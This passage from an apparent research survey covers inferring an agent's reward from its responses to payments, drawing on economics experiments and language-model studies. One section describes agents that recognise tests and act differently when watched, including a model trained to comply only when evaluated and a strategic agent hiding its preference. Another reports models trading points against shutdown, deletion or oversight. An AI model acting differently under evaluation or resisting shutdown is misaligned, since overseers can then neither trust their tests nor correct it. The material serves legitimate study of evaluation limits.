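Even with a delay, a buyer may lie by refusing a price just below her value, since doing so costs her almost nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues allow for this in their binary search by having the seller extend the remaining range past the tested price by a quarter of the old range's width after each answer. Each answer then shrinks the range to three quarters of its old width instead of half, so finding the value to one part in 1,000 takes about 24 answers instead of 10. While waiting, the seller uses earlier answers to set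 a price the buyer is sure to accept, so the buyer's patience adds a fixed amount to the seller's loss instead of multiplying it.

Collecting answers in batches and acting on them only when a batch is complete has a similar effect. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any batch method can be turned into one with a delay as long as the batch, with no more than twice the loss.

To choose the delay, the experimenter needs to know how patient the agent is. Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for some games by running several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. A search with too short a delay may settle on a false range, so they use only answers that agree with all the searches with longer delays. The loss is larger than when the agent's patience is known.

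In an environment with many states, the experimenter can allow for small lies by loosening the inequalities that define the consistent set. But a lie reduces the agent's expected total reward least in states the agent seldom reaches. If the discounted probability of reaching a state is 0.01, a false choice there reduces that total by a hundredth as much as it would at the start. So even if the agent's total loss is limited to ε, a lie in that state can lose it up to 100ε, measured from that state onward, and the inequalities there have to be loosened enough to allow for this.

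### Agents that recognise a test

Delay works when the agent knows its answers matter but can't benefit from them soon. The problem is harder when the agent can tell experiments from ordinary use and behaves differently in each.

To state the problem formally, let z be a signal the agent can see, which is either "test" or "use" and stays the same throughout a run. The reward R(s, a, z) may depend on it. Consider two rewards with

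R(s, a, test) = R′(s, a, test) for every state and action,

but with different values, by more than shaping, when z is "use". In a test with payment Δ, one agent plans for R(s, a, test) + Δ and the other for R′(s, a, test) + Δ. These are the same, so both agents have the same optimal policies in every test, whatever the payments, transitions or discount factor. No series of tests can rule out one reward without ruling out the other.

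For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever the experimenter is watching. One agent always likes being in B, while another likes B when the lamp is on and A when it is off. An experimenter who can make unlimited payments and changes to the environment can identify both agents' rewards for rooms with the lamp on, up to an added constant, but can learn nothing about their rewards for rooms with the lamp off. The earlier results are correct, but they assume that the reward doesn't depend on whether anybody is watching.

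Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version for tests of AI systems. If two hypotheses about a system predict the same behaviour in every situation the tests cover, but different behaviour elsewhere, the tests can't show which is true. The theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists, so it follows almost directly from its premises. How much it matters depends on whether real agents can recognise tests and whether other knowledge about them rules out one of the hypotheses.

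There is some evidence that agents can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some advanced language models say in their reasoning that they are being tested, and that this awareness affects their behaviour. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, but not how often it does.

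An agent can behave differently in tests without intending to mislead anyone. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a simulated grid where a bridge crosses lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the bridges have them in deployment. Three different agents can pass the tests: one that avoids lava everywhere, one that relies on the guardrails and falls in without them, and one that takes the safe route only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise prefers a risky shortcut.

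A strategic agent may also have the same reward in both settings. Suppose it likes room A but expects the experimenter to lock it out of A after finding this out. It may then stay in room B during the test to protect its later access to A. A large enough incentive to go to A would outweigh the loss it expects, but an experimenter who doesn't know the size of that loss would still misjudge its reward.

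### Making tests hard to recognise

If the agent can't tell a test from ordinary use, it can't behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference by the information I, measured in natural units, that the agent's observations carry about which setting it is in. When both settings are equally likely, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

√(2I).

If the agent's best guess is right 55% of the time in either setting, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If it is right 90% of the time, the difference is at most 86 points, and an agent that acts on its guess can reach 80. Even a small permitted difference could include a rare but very important action.

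Mixing experiments with ordinary use also reduces the reward for lying. In the original two-round example, suppose the agent knows that the experimenter will act on a refusal with probability p. Refusing then benefits the agent only if 4pβ is greater than 1. If p is 1/4 or less, no discounting agent would refuse, though more rounds at the higher payment could make lying worthwhile again.

The most informative experiments are often the easiest to recognise. Most people would notice something unusual if they were offered 100 to walk out of a room, or if a door suddenly stopped working. An experimenter who keeps prices and surroundings within their normal range faces the same limits as one with a low cap on payments.

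### Making honesty pay

An agent that faces only one offer has no later offers to influence. Amin and colleagues note that earlier work on pricing avoided strategic behaviour by having a new buyer arrive each round, so no buyer's answer affected her own future prices. An experimenter could likewise make one offer to each of many agents. This works if the agents all have the same reward and don't care what the others are offered. Members of a trade union might care, and refuse a low wage to help the next applicant.

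With one agent, the experimenter can fix all the offers in advance. This removes the agent's reason to lie but also rules out binary search. Locating a gap between 0 and 8 to within 0.01 takes 10 offers with binary search and 799 with a fixed list.

A one-round auction described by Amin and colleagues gets the same information from a single bid. The buyer names the most she would pay, the seller draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by naming her true value.

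In the room example, the agent would name the smallest payment for which it would stay in A. The experimenter would then draw a payment between 0 and 8, with every amount equally likely, and offer it only if it was at least as large as the agent's figure. If the agent's true gap is 1 and it names 3, it misses every payment between 1 and 3, which lowers its reward by 0.25 on average. Naming 1.2 lowers it by only 0.0025, so the agent has little reason to be precise.

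This keeps the answer truthful only if nothing outside the auction depends on it. If the experimenter will later use the inferred reward to decide how much to pay the agent, or whether to let it into room A, the agent will also consider how its answer affects that decision. An agent that expects to gain more than 0.25 from appearing to have a gap of 3 will name 3. The experimenter can increase the agent's loss from lying by repeating the draw or raising the stakes, but has to know roughly how much the agent expects to gain from lying.

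## What has been tried on people and on AI systems

Economists have used real changes in pay to measure what people want and have checked their estimates against behaviour under other pay rules. The experiments on language models covered here describe rewards and penalties in text but do not deliver them.

### Two names for one model

Economists call their version of IRL dynamic discrete choice. A person's choices can seem random because the reasons for them are hidden, as when a worker stays at home one day because a child is ill. Dynamic discrete choice treats these hidden reasons as shocks, which randomly raise or lower the value of each option.

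Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an observer can't tell a person with hidden shocks from a softmax agent that earns a bonus for varied choices. The proof assumes that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. If option a is worth x_a before its shock, it turns out to be the best option with probability

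exp(x_a) / Σ_b exp(x_b),

and the best option is worth log Σ_b exp(x_b) on average.

The softmax agent has no hidden shocks. It chooses its probabilities q_a to maximise

Σ_a q_a x_a − Σ_a q_a log q_a,

where the second term is the bonus for variety. The solution is the same set of probabilities, and the maximum is the same log Σ_b exp(x_b). The two agents therefore choose alike in every state and expect the same value from being there, so they also agree on how much it is worth to reach each state.

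Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0.5. The softmax agent and the person with hidden shocks both pick the first option 62% of the time and expect a value of 1.47. The softmax agent gets 0.81 from the options themselves and 0.66 from the bonus. The person gets more than 1 on average because they can take the second option on days when the shocks make it the better choice.

Kang's result holds for any reward, so it still holds after an experimenter adds a payment. Payments can't show whether a person has hidden reasons or likes variety, but they can be used to measure the size of the shocks in money, just as one payment reveals an unknown temperature.

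### Paying teachers to come to school

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) used real pay to measure how much teachers valued a day off. The teachers worked in one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India, run by the non-governmental organisation Seva Mandir. Before the experiment, they were absent 44% of the time.

In September 2003, Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time. A teacher who attended d days in a month earned

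500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10) rupees.

Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees a month however often they came. Over the next 30 months, 21% of the teachers with cameras were absent during unannounced visits, compared with 42% of the comparison teachers. Unlike the day-care fine, this incentive had the intended effect.

The fall in absence could have come from the money or from the daily monitoring. The pay rule helps separate the two effects because it gives teachers different incentives at different times. A teacher who has attended only 5 days, with 5 working days left in the month, can't exceed 10 days, so the bonus gives them no reason to come in. A teacher who has already attended 10 days earns 50 rupees for each further day. When the next month begins, both teachers' counts restart at zero.

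If money affects attendance, teachers who missed one month's bonus should attend more as soon as the next month starts. Duflo and colleagues found that these teachers were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of a month than on the last day of the month before. Teachers who had earned a bonus showed no such increase.

To predict attendance under other pay rules, the researchers built a dynamic discrete choice model. The state is the day of the month and the number of days attended so far. Each day, the teacher either works or takes the day off, which is worth

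μ + ε.

Here μ is the average value of a day off compared with a day at work, ε is that day's shock, and β converts rupees into the same units. The shocks follow a normal distribution, so the choice probabilities differ slightly from softmax. On the last day of the month, a teacher who has already attended 10 days works if 50β is greater than μ + ε. On earlier days, the teacher also considers how working today affects the chance of earning a bonus later.

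Dividing μ by β gives the value of a day off in rupees. The simplest of the eight versions of the model assumes that all teachers have the same μ and that each day's shock is independent of the last. In that version, a day off is worth about 32 rupees. Another version, Model V, allows shocks to persist, since an illness can last several days, and divides the teachers into two types. For the larger type, about 98% of teachers, a day off is worth about −33 rupees, which means that on an average day they would rather work even without the bonus.

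### Why prediction counts for more than fit

The researchers estimated these versions using only the teachers with cameras. They then set the bonus to zero and compared the predictions with what teachers on flat pay had done. Seva Mandir provided another test when it changed the pay rule in December 2006, after the researchers had written the first version of their paper. Under the new rule, teachers earned 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 rupees for each day after that.

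The table shows the average number of days worked per month.

| | Original bonus | Flat pay | New bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What teachers did | 17.2 | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| Simplest version | 17.2 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| Separate μ for each teacher | 17.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| Persistent shocks and two types (Model V) | 16.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |

The simplest version matches average attendance under the original bonus almost exactly, and slightly better than Model V does. But it predicts that teachers on flat pay would work on only about 6% of days. It overestimates the effect of the bonus because it ignores differences between teachers. Those who have already attended often in a month have the strongest incentive to keep coming, but they also tend to be healthier or more diligent, and the model attributes all of their extra attendance to the bonus.

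Average attendance under the original bonus alone gave no reason to reject this version of the model. Fit is weak evidence because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The model's prediction for a different pay rule failed, which revealed that it had the wrong sign for the value of a day off.

Under the new bonus, attendance rose by only 0.2 days, while Model V predicted a rise of 1.0. Assuming no change would have been more accurate. The comparison with flat pay is a harder test because attendance there was more than four days lower, and Model V predicted it to within a tenth of a day. However, the researchers had eight versions to compare, and the other three they favoured predicted between 1.6 and 3.1 days too few.

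The flat-pay test also assumes that teachers without cameras faced the same pressure from their supervisors as teachers with them. Model V's success suggests that monitoring had little effect of its own. But if the cameras did raise attendance and the model misjudged the bonus, the two errors could have cancelled each other out.

A model that perfectly predicted attendance under every pay rule would still not identify a unique reward. Duflo and colleagues point out that μ combines the value of free time, any enjoyment of teaching and the unpleasantness of a supervisor's rebuke. A teacher who loves the job and one who fears rebukes could have the same μ and respond identically to any bonus. Seva Mandir could distinguish them by ending the rebukes, which would change the second teacher's attendance but not the first's.

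Potential shaping leaves a further ambiguity. Suppose one teacher gets satisfaction worth 30 rupees from each day in the classroom, as it happens. Another gets the same satisfaction for each day attended, but feels all of it at the end of the month. The model has no discounting, so both teachers get the same total from any pattern of attendance and make the same choices under every pay rule. Their choices could differ if the second teacher had to leave before the end of the month and expected to miss that satisfaction.

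The estimates can still be useful for setting pay. Duflo and colleagues calculate that paying 75 rupees for each day beyond 21 would produce about 17 days of attendance for 22% less money. The loving and the fearful teacher would respond in the same way, so Seva Mandir wouldn't need to tell them apart. But this rule is less like the ones teachers faced, so the model is more likely to be wrong about it.

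### Points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) looked for similar switching points in nine large language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*. Each model was told to maximise its points in a game where it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", with an intensity from 1 to 10. Others said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The intensity was sometimes described in words instead, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" or "exhilarating".

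The researchers ran each prompt 50 times. Without any pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. With pain on the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 at low intensities and mostly gave up the extra point at high ones. Across all the prompts, four of the nine models made at least one switch of this kind.

The models differed in how sharply they switched. Each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.23 for Command R+. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, avoided pain at every intensity and almost always chose points over pleasure.

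If a model chooses as a softmax agent and its dislike of pain grows in proportion to the stated intensity, its switching point gives an exchange rate between points and pain. For example, a model that switches at intensity 5 would treat one extra point as worth five units of described pain. That rate doesn't give the scale of the model's reward, because nobody knows independently what a point or a unit of pain is worth to it.

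A more basic difference is that the teachers received their rupees, while the models received no pain and earned points that existed only in the text. The experimenters changed what each prompt described, but had no independent evidence that this changed anything the model was trying to obtain.

Keeling and colleagues discuss several other explanations for the choices. Companies train their models to follow the user's instructions, which favours choosing 3, and to avoid harm, which favours avoiding pain. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, saying it would not encourage self-harm. A model may also use what it has learned about how strongly pain motivates people to imitate a human choice, without being motivated by pain itself.

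Some models also seem to have misunderstood the verbal scales. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". The model may have misjudged how severe "excruciating" is, in which case an experimenter who inferred its reward from these choices would wrongly conclude that the reward rises again at the worst intensity.

### Threats of shutdown

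*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that might matter more to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 led to less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 gave the model free time. The researchers tested eight models and ran each prompt 50 times at every intensity from 0 to 10. At intensity 0 there was no consequence, so a model that still avoided 3 was probably reacting to the wording.

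That gave 48 combinations of model and consequence:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Choices changed significantly with intensity | 23 |
| The switching point was within the range tested | 15 |
| Choices showed a coherent trade-off, by the researchers' criteria | 5 |
| No detectable trade-off | 26 |

(The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure for coherent trade-offs, equivalent to 4 combinations.)

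The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. The results count against a single stable reward that covers all these consequences. But the absence of a trade-off is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model could never gain more than one extra point. A model that avoids shutdown at every intensity may have a strong preference that one point can't outweigh, just as a capped payment may be too small to change the behavior of an agent with large rewards. Offering 30 or 300 points for the same choice would test this.

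Even a clear switching point would not show why the model avoided a consequence. It might dislike losing computing power for its own sake, or expect to score fewer points in later rounds because of the loss. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore compared the models' choices in a final round with their choices in a game that continued. The choices did not follow the pattern expected from purely strategic play, but this doesn't establish that the models cared about the consequences in themselves. As in the earlier game, nobody carried out the threats or gave the models free time.

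### Preferences that don't affect the work

Another approach is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fit a utility, or score, to each outcome. The further one outcome's utility is above another's, the more often the model should choose it. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used this method and found that language models' choices form coherent rankings. Developers did not intend some of these preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

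Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models over four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

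Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

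The researchers collected 8,400 of these comparisons. They also checked whether other changes to the prompt affected quality. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
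| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promised outcome had no clear effect. It also had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. But telling the model to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also rule out some other reasons for the lack of effect. Offering outcomes with much higher utilities did no better than offering outcomes with slightly higher ones. Offering preferred outcomes did no better than offering nothing, even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

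The study's fitted utilities predicted answers to new questions of the same type well, but they failed to predict behaviour when the model had to act to get an outcome. The model of teachers passed a harder test because it predicted the behaviour of teachers who faced a different incentive.

One remaining explanation is that the models did not believe the offer. A model that cared about saving lives would have no reason to write a better essay if it thought the sponsor was fictional. It may also have recognised the competition as a test. A real payment would avoid the first problem, provided the model had reason to believe in it. For example, the researchers could donate to a charity the model chose and show it evidence of earlier donations.

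Alternatively, the fitted utilities may describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. A planner that produces plausible answers can generate a coherent ranking without using it to decide anything else. Zhou and Ackerman favour a similar interpretation and conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate behaviour elsewhere. They note that they did not test the most advanced models and that such goals could still appear in other settings.

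The harmful outcomes did make the work worse, which complicates this conclusion. The researchers excluded outright refusals, but they chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect could reflect either a real aversion to the outcome or a trained reaction to harmful text. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that donation advice matched the models' measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

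### Inferring a reward from generated text

IRL can also treat writing as a sequence of choices. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and each action has only one possible result. A language model picks words with softmax probabilities, so the logarithm of each word's probability is a reward that fits perfectly, but this reward is only another way of describing how the model writes.

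Suppose the model is a softmax agent that plans over whole answers, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. An observer can then use Kim and colleagues' result for agents with a deadline to compare the total rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If the model gives one answer twice as often as another, the more frequent answer's total reward must be higher by log 2, or about 0.69. This comparison doesn't show how the reward is divided among the words.

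Information about training can narrow the possibilities. Developers often start with one model and train it to earn a reward r, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. If π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and λ is the weight on the penalty, the best possible answer probabilities are proportional to π₀ exp(r/λ). Rearranging gives

r = λ log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt.

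For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 4%, while another stays at 1%. The first answer must have earned about 0.14 more reward than the second. This formula holds only if training reached the best possible policy, which real training may not do. It also recovers the reward that the developers used, which may not be what the trained model pursues.

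An experimenter might try to reward a model for using a word by adding a bonus to the word's score just before the model picks it. At a temperature of 1, a bonus of Δ multiplies the odds of the word by exp(Δ). This happens with any model, whatever its goals, because it follows from how the program turns scores into probabilities. If the bonus applied only to a word near the end of an answer, an agent that knew about it and planned ahead would change its earlier words to reach the point where the bonus applies. The language model would not, because it has no information about the bonus.

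### Changing the reward an agent sees

These problems arise because the method needs an agent that plans for R + Δ. Training an agent by rewarding it doesn't guarantee that it will plan this way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward, but the resulting agent may not represent the reward or try to maximise it. After training, the reward signal may be absent.

One proposed experiment would test whether an agent follows its reward signal. Researchers would show the agent its most recent reward during training, then change the displayed reward during a test. In the two-room example, the agent could see a 1 each time it stays in B during training. During the test, it would see a 1 for staying in A and a 0 for staying in B.

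An agent that has learned to pursue being in B would keep going there, while one that has learned to pursue whatever the display rewards would move to A once it discovered the change. To discover this, it would need a memory to compare the rewards it had seen, and would have to try staying in A at least once. If the agent did badly by both standards, the unfamiliar display might have confused it. Researchers could compare the agent with one that never sees its reward and with one that sees in advance what each action will earn.

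The result would show whether changing the display can serve as an incentive. If the agent ignores the display, the experimenter has changed only an observation, and the agent's refusal to move to A would not show how large a real incentive it would need. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

None of these studies planted a known objective in a trained model and recovered it by changing the model's incentives. In the maze and walk-home simulations, the researchers knew the true rewards, but they had programmed the agents to plan for them. Researchers testing a trained model would first have to show that it responds to payments as rewards. One team could then train several models on different rewards, and a second team, not told which model had which reward, could try to infer each one by using payments and changing the environment. Recovering a training reward would be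 good evidence for the method, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned a different objective from the one its developers rewarded.
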